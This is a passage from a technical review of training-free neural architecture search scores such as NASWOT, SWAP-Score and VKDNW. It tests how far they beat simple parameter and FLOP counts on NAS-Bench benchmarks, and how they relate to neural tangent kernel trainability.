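Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) report the largest gap between the starting and trained kernels, in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*. They trained a network to predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting from its chemical composition alone. The network's average error was 2.11 kelvin. Kernel regression had an error of 2.24 kelvin with the trained kernel and 21.7 kelvin with the starting kernel. The last figure may exaggerate the gap, because that regression may have had a poorly chosen setting. The results table lists an average temperature of 17.5 kelvin, and if this is the average for the data, predicting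 zero for every material would have given a smaller error than the starting kernel did.

A network's kernel can keep improving after the network fits its training data. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained a small ReLU network to add numbers modulo 97, where sums wrap around as on a clock. Between updates 3,000 and 20,000, the kernel developed a periodic structure that matches the task, although training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time. In a case like this, even a perfect forecast of how fast the network fits its training data would miss part of what it learns.

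The training settings also affect how the kernel changes. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) studied training at the "edge of stability", where the learning rate is about as high as it can be before training becomes unstable, and found that training there increases the kernel's alignment with the target. Its theoretical analysis covers two-layer linear networks. If the result carries over to image classifiers, how much an architecture benefits from training depends partly on the learning rate, which a score computed from the starting kernel alone does not include.

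*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (Marreddy and Liu, 2026) provides some support for the defenders. Marreddy and Liu trained a convolutional and a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and measured how much of the labels lies along each eigenvector of the kernel. Outside the top few eigenvectors, the square of this amount was roughly proportional to the square of the eigenvalue, so an eigenvector with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller has about 10,000 times less of the squared label signal. This relationship held throughout training, even though the kernel could change, so at least one property of the starting kernel carries over to the trained one.

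The same relationship counts against the condition number, which depends on the smallest eigenvalue. Marreddy and Liu trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared its loss with the standard bound based on that eigenvalue. The bound stayed almost flat while the actual loss fell quickly, because the direction the network learns slowest contains almost none of what it has to learn. A formula that uses all the eigenvalues, tr[(I - ηK)^(2t) K], closely matched the actual loss.

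## The objection that the measures mostly track network size

A measure could correlate with accuracy only because larger networks tend to score higher and be more accurate. Yang and colleagues argue that this explains most of the success of the region count, the condition number and NASWOT. If they are right, the parameter count would rank architectures about as well, without images, gradients or random weights.

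### Why larger networks score higher

In NAS-Bench-201, every convolution in a cell includes a layer of ReLU units, while pooling and skip connections have none. Replacing a pooling operation with a convolution therefore adds both weights and units. Each extra unit adds places where the network's linear formula can change and doubles the number of conceivable activation patterns. NASWOT depends on size even more directly, because the entries of its matrix grow with the number of units.

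The condition number has no built-in link to network size, since it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the neural tangent kernel. But cells with low condition numbers contain many 3-by-3 convolutions, the operation with the most weights, so the condition number probably still correlates somewhat with size.

Yang and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau between each measure and the parameter count. They reversed the sign of the condition number so that higher is better for all three measures.

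| Measure | NAS-Bench-101 | NAS-Bench-201 |
|---|---|---|
| Region count | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Condition number | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| NASWOT | 0.62 | 0.56 |

They describe all of these correlations as high, which is fair for NASWOT but less so for the condition number. NASWOT orders roughly 78% of network pairs in NAS-Bench-201 the same way as parameter count does, while the condition number does so for only about 65%.

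NASWOT correlates even more closely with the number of units than with the number of weights. In *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures*, Ning, Tang and colleagues (2021) compared it with a count of ReLU layers and found a tau of 0.60 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.88 on both NAS-Bench-201 and NAS-Bench-301. A NAS-Bench-201 cell has between zero and six convolutions, so the layer count takes only seven values and ties about 23% of pairs. With that many ties, tau can barely exceed 0.88, even with the standard correction for them. On NAS-Bench-201, NASWOT therefore seems to order nearly all the untied pairs by their number of ReLU layers.

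This also explains why NASWOT tends to score 1-by-1 convolutions above 3-by-3 ones, a bias that Ning and colleagues criticise. Both add the same number of units, so the larger filter should do little to raise the score, although it often makes the network more accurate.

### Picking the largest of 100 networks

To test how well size works in a search, Yang and colleagues drew 100 random networks and kept the one with the best score. They did this five times for each measure. The table gives the average test accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 (with standard deviations in brackets) and the time needed to score 100 networks.

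| Chosen by | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 93.2% (0.5) | 70.1% (0.8) | 41.6% (4.1) | 3 s |
| Region count | 92.3% (1.1) | 66.2% (5.0) | 43.1% (2.5) | 60 s |
| Condition number | 91.9% (1.7) | 66.6% (4.3) | 41.4% (4.9) | 181 s |
| NASWOT | 92.6% (0.9) | 69.3% (1.4) | 43.3% (2.9) | 48 s |

The parameter count did best on both CIFAR datasets, but five repeats are too few to show that it is really better. On CIFAR-100 it beat the region count by almost four points, but the region count's results varied so much that the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. No measure in the table differs from the parameter count by more than two standard errors. On NAS-Bench-101, NASWOT is above the parameter count in one of the paper's tables (92.8%) and below it in another (91.95%), while the parameter count stays at about 92.6%.

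The experiment is still a problem for the measures. They take up to 60 times as long to compute as the parameter count, so they should clearly beat it, and none does. Even the full TE-NAS search did only about as well as choosing the largest of 100 random networks. When Yang and colleagues ran its official code, the search took 682 seconds and averaged 93.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.44% on CIFAR-100, below the published 93.90% and 71.24%.

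Another test added each measure's ranking to the ranking by parameter count. If the measures contained much information beyond size, the combination should have beaten size alone. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every combination came within 0.4 points of the parameter count, and only one of the six was better (NASWOT on CIFAR-10, by 0.12 points). All three combinations did better on ImageNet-16-120, by 0.8 to 2.1 points, but the results there are the noisiest.

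### Networks with equal parameter counts

A more direct test is to compare networks of the same size. Yang and colleagues did this with eight groups of NAS-Bench-201 networks. Each group contained between 135 and 1,602 networks with the same number of parameters, ranging from 0.37 million to 1.05 million across the groups. They again drew 100 networks, kept the one with the best score, and repeated this five times, with a random choice as the baseline.

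NASWOT did worse than all the other measures and worse than random choice. The paper shows each group's accuracies only in a graph, without exact figures for the three measures. It reports that a score based on brief training beat all three in every group, usually by more than one percentage point.

A cell's parameter count depends only on how many convolutions of each kind it has. The 0.62-million group, for example, contains 810 networks, exactly the number of cells with two 3-by-3 and two 1-by-1 convolutions (90 ways to place them, times nine ways to fill the other two connections). Six of the eight group sizes exactly match the number of cells with a particular mix of convolutions, and the other two nearly do. Networks in the same group therefore also have the same number of ReLU layers, which is the main thing NASWOT seems to measure.

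Networks in equal-size groups are also harder to rank, because they lack the differences in accuracy that come with size. In another of the paper's experiments, Yang and colleagues measured the angle between a network's last-layer weights before and after training, which they chose because it depends only weakly on size. A smaller angle should mean higher accuracy. Even so, the angle's tau with accuracy weakened from -0.50 among 50 networks of different sizes to -0.25 among 50 networks of equal size.

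A narrower range of accuracies can make a good measure look useless, but it cannot explain why NASWOT did *worse* than chance. One possible reason is that too much separation between the images' activation patterns may hurt generalisation, as it did in Xiao and colleagues' deep networks with large starting weights. When the number of units is fixed, NASWOT can rise only if these patterns differ more, so picking the highest of 100 scores would favour extreme separation.

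Comparing networks with equal parameter counts also tests only a small part of the ranking problem. The parameter count takes just 28 different values in NAS-Bench-201, yet only about 9% of network pairs have equal counts. A measure could misorder all of those pairs and still order most pairs correctly.

### What remains after allowing for size

Partial correlation uses the whole search space and estimates how closely a score and accuracy would be related if size were held constant. Let s be the score, a the accuracy and p the parameter count. Then

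τ(s, a given p) = (τ_sa - τ_sp τ_ap) / √((1 - τ_sp²)(1 - τ_ap²))

The product τ_sp τ_ap is roughly the correlation with accuracy that a score would have if it only tracked size. If τ_sa is no larger than this product, the score appears to add no information beyond size. If τ_sp is zero, none of the score's correlation with accuracy comes from size.

Published figures allow a rough calculation. Ning and colleagues report a tau of 0.57 between parameter count and CIFAR-100 accuracy on NAS-Bench-201. On the part of NAS-Bench-101 that they tested, the tau between parameter count and accuracy is 0.27. The table combines these values with the size correlations above and the reported correlations with accuracy.

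| Measure and search space | Tau with accuracy | Tau with size | Partial tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number, NAS-Bench-201 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Region count, NAS-Bench-201 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| NASWOT, NAS-Bench-201 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Condition number, NAS-Bench-101 | 0.09 | 0.36 | about 0 |
| NASWOT, NAS-Bench-101 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

These estimates combine results from different papers and samples, so the second decimal is unreliable. They suggest that the objection is too strong for NAS-Bench-201, where each measure keeps most of its correlation with accuracy after accounting for size. The objection looks right for the condition number on NAS-Bench-101, where tracking size alone would produce a tau of about 0.10 and the actual tau is 0.09.

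The correlation that remains on NAS-Bench-201 may come largely from detecting broken cells. If missing connections cut a convolution off from the input, its weights still add to the parameter count but do nothing useful, and a score computed from gradients or activations can reflect this. NAS-Bench-101 has few networks that cannot learn, which would explain why much less correlation remains there. For NASWOT, some of the remaining correlation probably also comes from the number of ReLU layers, which the parameter count captures only partly.

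Krishnakumar and colleagues tried to remove biases towards size and similar properties. They measured each bias as the Pearson correlation between a score and a property of the architecture. NASWOT's correlation with parameter count was 0.74 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.95 on NAS-Bench-301. Accuracy's correlation with parameter count was only 0.09 and 0.47 on the same benchmarks, so NASWOT scores large networks far higher than their accuracy justifies.

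Their correction divides the score f by the biased property b plus a constant C:

f'(a) = f(a) / (b(a) + C)

A very large C leaves the ranking almost unchanged, while a smaller C penalises the property more. C was chosen in three ways: to bring the bias as close to zero as possible, to match the bias of accuracy, or to maximise the correlation with accuracy. For NASWOT on NAS-Bench-301, the property was the number of convolutions in a cell minus the number of pooling operations.

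| Aim of the correction | Correlation with the property | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| No bias | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Same bias as accuracy | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Highest correlation with accuracy | 0.78 | 0.49 |

Removing the bias removed almost all of NASWOT's predictive power, and NASWOT predicted best with no correction. The correction formula is crude, however, so this result supports Yang and colleagues less strongly than it appears to. For example, with C = 10, a network that scores 1,500 and has two more convolutions than pooling operations gets a corrected score of 125, while one that scores 1,650 and has eight more gets 92. NASWOT scores differ by fairly small percentages, so the divisor can easily outweigh those differences, and the corrected ranking then mostly reflects the divisor. A fairer test would subtract the part of the score that size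 predicts, as partial correlation in effect does.

The correction helped a different score, synflow, which comes from research on removing unneeded weights and strongly favours large cells. On CIFAR-100 in NAS-Bench-201, reducing synflow's correlation with cell size from 0.57 to 0.35 raised its correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71. Accuracy's correlation with cell size is also 0.35. When the bias was removed completely, synflow's correlation with accuracy fell to 0.64, because larger cells are somewhat more accurate.

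### Parameter and FLOP counts as baselines

Size can also mean the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one image, usually called FLOPs. A weight in an early convolutional layer uses more operations than one in a later layer, where the image is smaller, because it is applied at more positions. Ning and colleagues compared NASWOT with the number of weights, FLOPs, and the number of ReLU layers, using Kendall's tau to measure how closely each one's ranking of networks matched their ranking by CIFAR-10 accuracy. The two NDS spaces vary width and depth. ResNeXt is a version of ResNet that splits its convolutions into groups.

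| Score | NAS-Bench-101 (part) | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-301 | NDS ResNet | NDS ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASWOT | 0.290 | 0.611 | 0.539 | 0.182 | 0.459 |
| Parameter count | 0.274 | 0.606 | 0.515 | 0.334 | 0.479 |
| FLOPs | 0.274 | 0.606 | 0.487 | 0.600 | 0.668 |
| ReLU layers | 0.208 | 0.613 | 0.521 | not given | not given |

NASWOT beats the parameter count in the first three spaces, by at most 0.024. In the two NDS spaces, FLOPs do much better than NASWOT. Ning and colleagues recommend comparing every new measure with both the parameter count and FLOPs.

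Later work mostly supports this objection. Of the 13 scores that Krishnakumar and colleagues compared, NASWOT and FLOPs had the highest rank correlations with accuracy across their benchmarks. The survey *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* concludes that the proposed measures are not necessarily better than parameter or FLOP counts for ranking a whole search space. *AZ-NAS* (2024) makes the stronger claim that most training-free methods are ineffective compared with these two counts.

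The most recent comparison, *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), recomputed most of the scores under one protocol. It included a space called NATS-SSS, in which every network has the same connections and operations and only the layer widths vary. The figures are Spearman's rho, not Kendall's tau. The TE-NAS row gives the combined score, and the ZiCo score is higher when gradients vary little relative to their size.

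| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | NATS-SSS (widths only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.824 |
| FLOPs | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.512 |
| NASWOT | 0.759 | 0.309 | 0.488 |
| TE-NAS | 0.712 | 0.296 | 0.205 |
| ZiCo | 0.790 | 0.621 | 0.841 |

The paper concludes that no single measure robustly beats size both in spaces where structure varies and in spaces where size varies. That holds for NASWOT and TE-NAS, but the paper's results for ZiCo contradict the general claim. ZiCo beats the parameter count in all three columns and in a fourth space, TransNAS-Bench-101, where it scores 0.568 to the parameter count's 0.510. Its lead in NATS-SSS is only 0.017, about twice the typical variation between samples, so the disagreement may depend on what "robustly" means.

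The last column also counts against the claim that these measures merely track parameter count. If they did, they should do very well in a space where only width varies and parameter count has a rho of 0.824. TE-NAS reaches only 0.205. It must be responding to something other than the number of weights, but whatever that is correlates only weakly with accuracy in this space.

Network size is also not a single reliable baseline. FLOPs predict accuracy far better than the parameter count does in the NDS ResNet space, but far worse in NATS-SSS. Someone searching a new space would have to guess which count to use.

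### When a measure that follows size is still useful

Defenders of the measures can reply that a good predictor of accuracy should correlate with size to some extent, because more weights and units often make a network more accurate.

The brief-training score of Yang and colleagues shows what can happen when a measure carries little information about network size. It combines the training loss with the angle of the last layer's weights after 50 training steps on 100 images, and its tau with the parameter count is only 0.07. It was the best score within the equal-size groups, but across all of NAS-Bench-201 the networks it picked averaged 84.65% on CIFAR-10, far below the 93.2% for those picked by parameter count. It often chose cells made mostly of missing connections, skip connections and pooling. The last layer of such a network hardly turns during training because it has nothing useful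 to learn from, and the score counts this in the network's favor. Adding the parameter count to the score prevented these choices and raised the average to 93.46%.

*CoRA-NAS* offers similar evidence that size and structure both matter. Its combined ranking uses two size-related scores and three meant to reflect structure. Removing the part of the structure scores that could be predicted from the logarithm of the parameter count lowered the combined ranking's rho on NAS-Bench-201 from 0.92 to 0.82. This is still well above the 0.724 for parameter count alone, so the structure scores add something, but part of their value came from information they share with size.

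The usefulness of a measure that tracks network size depends on the search's size limit. Without a limit, choosing networks by such a measure will usually avoid the worst ones, but so will choosing them by parameter count. The largest cell in NAS-Bench-201 can be identified without a search, since it has a 3-by-3 convolution on all six connections.

When a network must fit a fixed size limit, such as 0.6 million weights in a phone app, most of the candidates worth considering are about the same size. The search then needs a measure that can separate networks of equal size, and NASWOT did worse than random choice at this. A limit on running time restricts size less, because two networks that take equally long to run can have very different numbers of weights. A measure that follows the parameter count could still help to choose between them.

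Size is also a poor guide to accuracy when the candidates differ in basic design. VGG networks are larger than ResNets but usually less accurate, and Yang and colleagues give fully connected and convolutional networks as another example. In such cases, a measure is most valuable if it can correctly rank networks that the parameter count misranks. Search spaces like NAS-Bench-201 offer few chances to test this, because size predicts accuracy fairly well in them.

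## The view that better statistics can rescue the two ideas

Trainability and expressivity may still be worth measuring despite the poor results of the condition number and the region count, because both scores are crude estimates. The condition number depends on a single noisy eigenvalue, and the region count reaches its maximum with ordinary images. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) acknowledges that existing scores do not consistently beat parameter and FLOP counts, but it proposes a new score based on expressivity and generalisation. Several other groups have taken the same approach.

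A new score could also predict accuracy better just by tracking network size more closely. It therefore matters whether its formula makes the score grow with the number of units or weights, and whether anyone has tested it on networks of equal size.

### Counting patterns per unit instead of per input

Peng and colleagues' SWAP-Score uses the same on/off record as the region count. The region count lists the states of all the units for each input and counts the distinct lists, whereas SWAP-Score lists the states of each unit across all the inputs and counts the distinct lists.

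| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | on | on | off | on | off | on |
| Image B | on | off | off | on | on | off |
| Image C | off | on | on | off | on | off |

All three rows differ, so the region count is 3, the most it can be with three images. Only the columns for units 1 and 4 match, so SWAP-Score is 5. In another network, units 1 to 3 might each be on, on, off across the three images, and units 4 to 6 might each be off, on, on. The rows would still differ and the region count would still be 3, but SWAP-Score would fall to 2, because the six units have only two distinct patterns.

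The ceiling rises from the number of inputs to the number of units, which is around 10,000 for the DARTS networks that Peng and colleagues tested. But the number of inputs still sets a limit, because with S images only 2^S different columns are possible for a ReLU unit. That is 65,536 for 16 images and 256 for eight.

This makes the main result rather puzzling. Peng and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 and found a Spearman's rho of 0.93 between SWAP-Score and accuracy, using batches of eight images. With eight images, the score cannot exceed 256. A network with 10,000 units could easily produce most of the 256 possible columns, so many networks should have nearly equal scores. With 128 images, the limit rises to 2^128, yet rho drops to 0.65. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to saturation. If nearly every unit has its own column, the score becomes little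 more than a count of units. Small batches seem to avoid this problem, but a higher ceiling cannot explain why they work so well.

Other tests of the score on convolutional networks gave weaker results. On NAS-Bench-301, which covers the same DARTS cells, rho is 0.58. *Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) compared many scores using Kendall's tau. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, SWAP-Score reached 0.64, ahead of NASWOT (0.60), the parameter count (0.58) and the condition number (0.35, with its sign reversed). In the NDS version of the DARTS space, it reached 0.45, behind NASWOT (0.48) and the parameter count (0.49). It also ranked below both in the ENAS, PNAS, NASNet and AmoebaNet spaces.

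### Correcting SWAP-Score for size

Extra units can only add columns, so SWAP-Score grows with the network. To counter this, Peng and colleagues multiply it by a bell-shaped function of the parameter count p:

f(p) = e^(-(p - μ)²/σ)

The function equals 1 when p = μ and decreases on both sides. If μ and σ are both 1, a network of size 1 keeps its whole score and one of size 2 keeps 37% of its score. Peng and colleagues choose μ and σ from the sizes of 1,000 random architectures, without using accuracies.

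They also applied the correction to the parameter count itself, which is a good check. The table gives Spearman's rho for CIFAR-10.

| Score | NAS-Bench-101 | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Parameter count, corrected | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| SWAP-Score | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| SWAP-Score, corrected | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the corrected SWAP-Score beats the corrected size counts by a clear margin, which is true on NAS-Bench-201 and NAS-Bench-301 but not on NAS-Bench-101, where the corrected parameter count does equally well. Preferring medium-sized networks is enough to get a rho of 0.76 there, and the activation patterns add no visible improvement. On NAS-Bench-201, the correction raises SWAP-Score's rho by 0.09 but leaves the parameter count's unchanged, so the patterns must contain information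 that size does not.

In a search, the correction mainly affects the size of the network found. Three six-minute searches of the DARTS space, identical except for μ and σ, found networks with 3.06, 3.48 and 4.3 million weights. Their test errors were 2.65%, 2.54% and 2.48%, so the largest network was also the most accurate.

### Why activation scores turn negative among the larger networks

A more direct test is to hold the number of ReLU units fixed. In *Beyond the Limits*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2025) nearly did this by grouping the networks in NAS-Bench-201 by their number of convolutions, which gave seven groups, evidently for cells with zero to six convolutions. Within each group, they calculated Spearman's rho between each score and CIFAR-10 accuracy, before and after applying their own fix.

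| Convolutions per cell | Average accuracy | SWAP-Score | SWAP-Score, fixed | NASWOT | NASWOT, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.3% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 81.1% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 87.4% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 92.3% | 0.23 | 0.78 | -0.01 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 92.9% | 0.01 | 0.69 | -0.38 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 93.2% | -0.25 | 0.72 | -0.73 | 0.68 |

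Both original scores work well among the weak networks at the top of the table but steadily less well further down. In the last group, NASWOT ranks the networks almost backwards.

In that group, all six connections are convolutions, so the cells differ only in whether each one is 1-by-1 or 3-by-3. This gives 2^6 = 64 cells with the same number of units. Their NASWOT scores all lie between about 206.6 and 207.1, and they fall as FLOPs rise. NASWOT therefore ranks cells with more 1-by-1 convolutions higher, although cells with more 3-by-3 convolutions are usually more accurate. This preference, which Ning and colleagues had already criticised, probably also explains why NASWOT did worse than random choice among networks of equal size.

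Kang and colleagues blame "high non-linearity". A convolution adds up the outputs of earlier ReLU units, and a 3-by-3 filter adds up nine times as many as a 1-by-1 filter. To test the idea, they stacked 100 convolutional layers and computed the scores from each layer's output. With ReLU units, the NASWOT score rose to a peak and then dropped sharply, and it dropped further with 5-by-5 filters than with 3-by-3 filters. Without ReLU units, they found no such problem. The experiment links larger filters to lower scores fairly convincingly. A lower NASWOT score means that the activation patterns of different images are more alike, and it is less clear why more non-linearity should cause this.

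Their fix has two parts, both of which apply only while computing the score:

- Each time a filter is applied, every value it would add up has a fixed chance of being set to zero (95% on NAS-Bench-201).
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the values for each image separately, replaces batch normalisation.

Kang and colleagues argue that masking works because each convolution then adds up fewer ReLU outputs. Another possible reason is that masking affects small filters more than large ones. In the first stage of a NAS-Bench-201 network, a 1-by-1 filter adds up 16 values, one per channel. If each value has a 95% chance of becoming zero, there is a 44% chance that all 16 do. A 3-by-3 filter adds up 144 values, and the chance that all of them become zero is below 0.1%. Masking at this rate therefore removes nearly half the outputs of small filters and almost none of those of large ones, which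 by itself could move cells with large filters up the ranking.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because changing the normalisation helps even without masking. The networks that NASWOT picked averaged 91.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Masking alone raised the average to 93.62%, the new normalisation alone to 93.48%, and both together to 94.00%.

Across all of NAS-Bench-201, the fix raises rho from 0.81 to 0.92 for SWAP-Score and from 0.78 to 0.83 for NASWOT. The gains are smaller on NAS-Bench-101, from 0.44 to 0.52 and from 0.32 to 0.36, and the fixed NASWOT is still slightly below the parameter count's 0.38. The masking rate is 95% on these two benchmarks but 50% in the DARTS space. Kang and colleagues report that results are not very sensitive to the rate, but someone searching a new space would have to guess it.

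### From the kernel to the Fisher information matrix

The most developed replacement for the condition number as a measure of trainability is VKDNW, introduced in *Training-free Neural Architecture Search through Variance of Knowledge of Deep Network Weights* (Týbl and Neumann, 2025). VKDNW uses the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column per weight and describes how much small changes to the weights alter the network's predicted class probabilities.

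This matrix is a close relative of the neural tangent kernel. Let J_n be the table of output gradients for image n, with one row per class and one column per weight. For m images, the Fisher matrix is

F = (1/m) Σ J_nᵀ S_n J_n

S_n has p_c(1 - p_c) on its diagonal and -p_c p_d elsewhere, where p_c and p_d are the predicted probabilities of classes c and d. The kernel's entries come from multiplying the same tables in the opposite order, J_i J_jᵀ. For any table A, AᵀA and AAᵀ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so without S_n the Fisher matrix would have the kernel's non-zero eigenvalues, divided by m. S_n adjusts these eigenvalues according to how confident the network is.

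In the earlier example, two images have gradients of length 1 and an inner product of 0.9, so the kernel's eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. If the network has two classes and a single output, and gives each class a probability of 0.5, S_n is 0.25 for both images. The non-zero eigenvalues of F are then 1.9/8 and 0.1/8, and their ratio is 19, the same as the kernel's condition number. The ratio would change if the network's probabilities were much closer to 0 or 1 for one image than for the other. Týbl and Neumann observe that untrained networks usually favour a few classes heavily, so they consider it important to keep S_n.

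The two matrices differ a great deal in size. A batch of 64 images with ten classes can produce at most 640 non-zero eigenvalues, while F has a row for every one of perhaps a million weights. Most of its eigenvalues are therefore zero, and its condition number is useless. Týbl and Neumann avoid this as follows:

1. Give the network random weights and feed in 64 images of random noise.
2. Pick one weight from each of the first 128 layers that have weights, and compute F for those weights alone.
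3. Take the nine deciles of its eigenvalues, leaving out the smallest and largest eigenvalues.
4. Divide each decile by their sum to get nine shares s_k, and compute the entropy, -Σ s_k log s_k.

Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, at log 9, or about 2.20. The entropy falls to 1.37 if each decile is twice the one before, and to 0.36 if each is ten times the one before. Like the condition number, the score is best when all the eigenvalues are equal, but a single extreme eigenvalue cannot dominate it. Sampling so few weights weakens the link to the full kernel, but the ranking hardly changes when Týbl and Neumann sample different weights or up to four per layer.

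Týbl and Neumann base their theoretical argument on the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics. With n training images, the variance of an unbiased estimate of the weights along a direction with eigenvalue λ is at least 1/(nλ). If the eigenvalues differ widely, the data determine some combinations of weights much more precisely than others. But the bound applies at the correct weights, not at random ones. Týbl and Neumann acknowledge this and rely on their experiments instead, so the objection to the kernel at initialisation applies to VKDNW too. The score also doesn't use labels, so it would presumably rate highly Xiao and colleagues' networks with perpendicular gradients, which failed to generalise.

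### What the entropy adds to a count of layers

VKDNW does not grow with the network, because it is always computed from nine shares that add up to 1. On NAS-Bench-201, its tau with the number of layers that have weights is between -0.11 and 0.04. To predict accuracy, Týbl and Neumann add that number of layers to the entropy so that the score also reflects size.

They describe the entropy as always lying between 0 and 1, so that it only breaks ties between networks with equal numbers of layers. That is true only for logarithms to base 9 or higher, not for natural logarithms. The error does no harm on NAS-Bench-201, because one more convolution in the cell adds a dozen or more layers to the network. It could change the ranking in a space where networks can differ by a single layer.

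The table shows Kendall's tau with accuracy on the 9,445 NAS-Bench-201 cells left after Týbl and Neumann removed those with unreachable parts.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TE-NAS | 0.536 | 0.537 | 0.523 |
| NASWOT | 0.571 | 0.607 | 0.605 |
| FLOPs | 0.623 | 0.586 | 0.545 |
| Number of layers | 0.626 | 0.646 | 0.623 |
| Number of layers plus entropy | 0.618 | 0.634 | 0.622 |

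This version of tau adjusts for ties, so the layer count loses little for leaving many pairs unranked, while the combined score has to rank them all. The entropy may therefore add something to the layer count, even though it at first appears to add nothing.

The full benchmark of 15,625 cells gives a rough estimate of how well the entropy orders tied pairs. About 23% of its pairs have the same number of convolutions. On CIFAR-10, tau is 0.580 for the layer count and 0.606 for the combined score. Without the adjustment for ties, the layer count's tau falls to 0.509, so the other 0.097 of the combined score's tau must come from the entropy's ordering of the tied pairs. This implies a tau of about 0.4 among those pairs, with about 70% of them in the right order.

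This estimate comes closest of their results to a test at equal size, and it is encouraging. Some of the effect probably comes from detecting broken cells, since the entropy adds less once those cells are removed. The groups also have equal numbers of layers but not of weights, so a preference for large filters could contribute.

### InTrain's two terms

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InTrain*, try to cover expressivity and trainability with one formula. The expressivity term estimates how many independent directions the activations in each layer occupy. They feed in random images, calculate how the layer's channels vary together, and take the eigenvalues λ_i of that covariance matrix. The effective number of dimensions is

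PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Four channels that vary equally and independently have a PR of 4. If all the variation lies in one direction, PR is 1. The term γ is the sum of log PR over all layers.

The trainability term looks at the gradients of a loss with random labels. For each block of weights, such as one layer's filters, Zhou and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the gradients by the largest absolute gradient. A low ratio means that a few weights receive most of the gradient. The term o is the sum of these ratios, and the score for a network with L layers is

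γ(1 + o) / log(L + 1)

Zhou and colleagues divide by the logarithm to make networks of different depths comparable, but the correction is far too weak. If every layer has a PR of 8 and a gradient ratio of 0.2, the score is about 68 with 20 layers and about 202 with 40. Doubling the depth triples the score, although no layer has improved. PR can also rise with the number of channels.

InTrain has a tau of 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.68 on ImageNet-16-120, all on NAS-Bench-201. Zhou and colleagues compare this with FLOPs and many other scores but leave out the number of layers, the obvious baseline for a score that adds up over layers. The layer count reaches 0.62 to 0.65 by Týbl and Neumann's figures, so InTrain's advantage over it may be only a few hundredths. On NAS-Bench-101, InTrain has a tau of 0.56, against 0.43 for the parameter count and 0.44 for FLOPs. This lead is larger,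 but the baselines are oddly high, since Ning and colleagues found 0.27 for both counts on part of the same benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that the terms must be multiplied because each property is useless without the other. In their experiments, the full score had a tau of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the expressivity term alone, 0.63 for the gradient term alone and 0.59 for their sum. Multiplying two positive numbers produces the same ranking as adding their logarithms, so the result shows that the scale of the terms matters, as it did when TE-NAS added ranks instead of raw values. It does not show that the two properties depend on each other.

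The benchmark results do not include a comparison at equal size, but Zhou and colleagues also searched for ImageNet networks under fixed FLOP limits, in a space of designs small enough for phones. At about 450 million FLOPs, InTrain's network reached 78.9% accuracy. Týbl and Neumann's search in the same space, which combined VKDNW with other scores, reached 78.8%, and AZ-NAS reached 78.6%. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

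Parameter count did far worse. Týbl and Neumann list a network chosen by parameter count at the same FLOP limit, and it reached only 63.5%. Maximising weights under a FLOP limit probably produces lopsided networks, with most of their weights in late layers, where each weight requires few operations. The 15-point gap is some of the best evidence that the newer scores measure more than size. But neither comparison includes a random network with the same number of FLOPs, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from good scores and how much from an unusually bad baseline.

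### Combined and automatically discovered scores

Combining several scores gives higher correlations than any of them alone. Týbl and Neumann multiply the ranks from five scores, including FLOPs and their own, and reach a tau of about 0.75 on all three NAS-Bench-201 datasets. Without their own score, tau on ImageNet-16-120 falls only from 0.743 to 0.735, so the other four supply almost all the information.

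*Dextr* (Asthana, Conrad and colleagues, 2025) combines the condition numbers of each layer's feature maps with a measure of how sharply the network's output curves as its input moves around a circle. The score needs only one unlabelled image. Its rho is 0.65 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.90 on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, compared with 0.38 and 0.72 for the parameter count. On NAS-Bench-301 its rho is 0.44, slightly below the parameter count's 0.46. The feature-map term is another sum over layers, so it also grows with depth.

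Lai and colleagues use a language model to write candidate formulas as short programs that combine NASWOT with three other scores, and an optimiser tunes the constants in each. The best program has a tau of 0.81 on the cells of NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, and 0.62 in the NDS version of the DARTS space, compared with 0.49 for the parameter count in that space.

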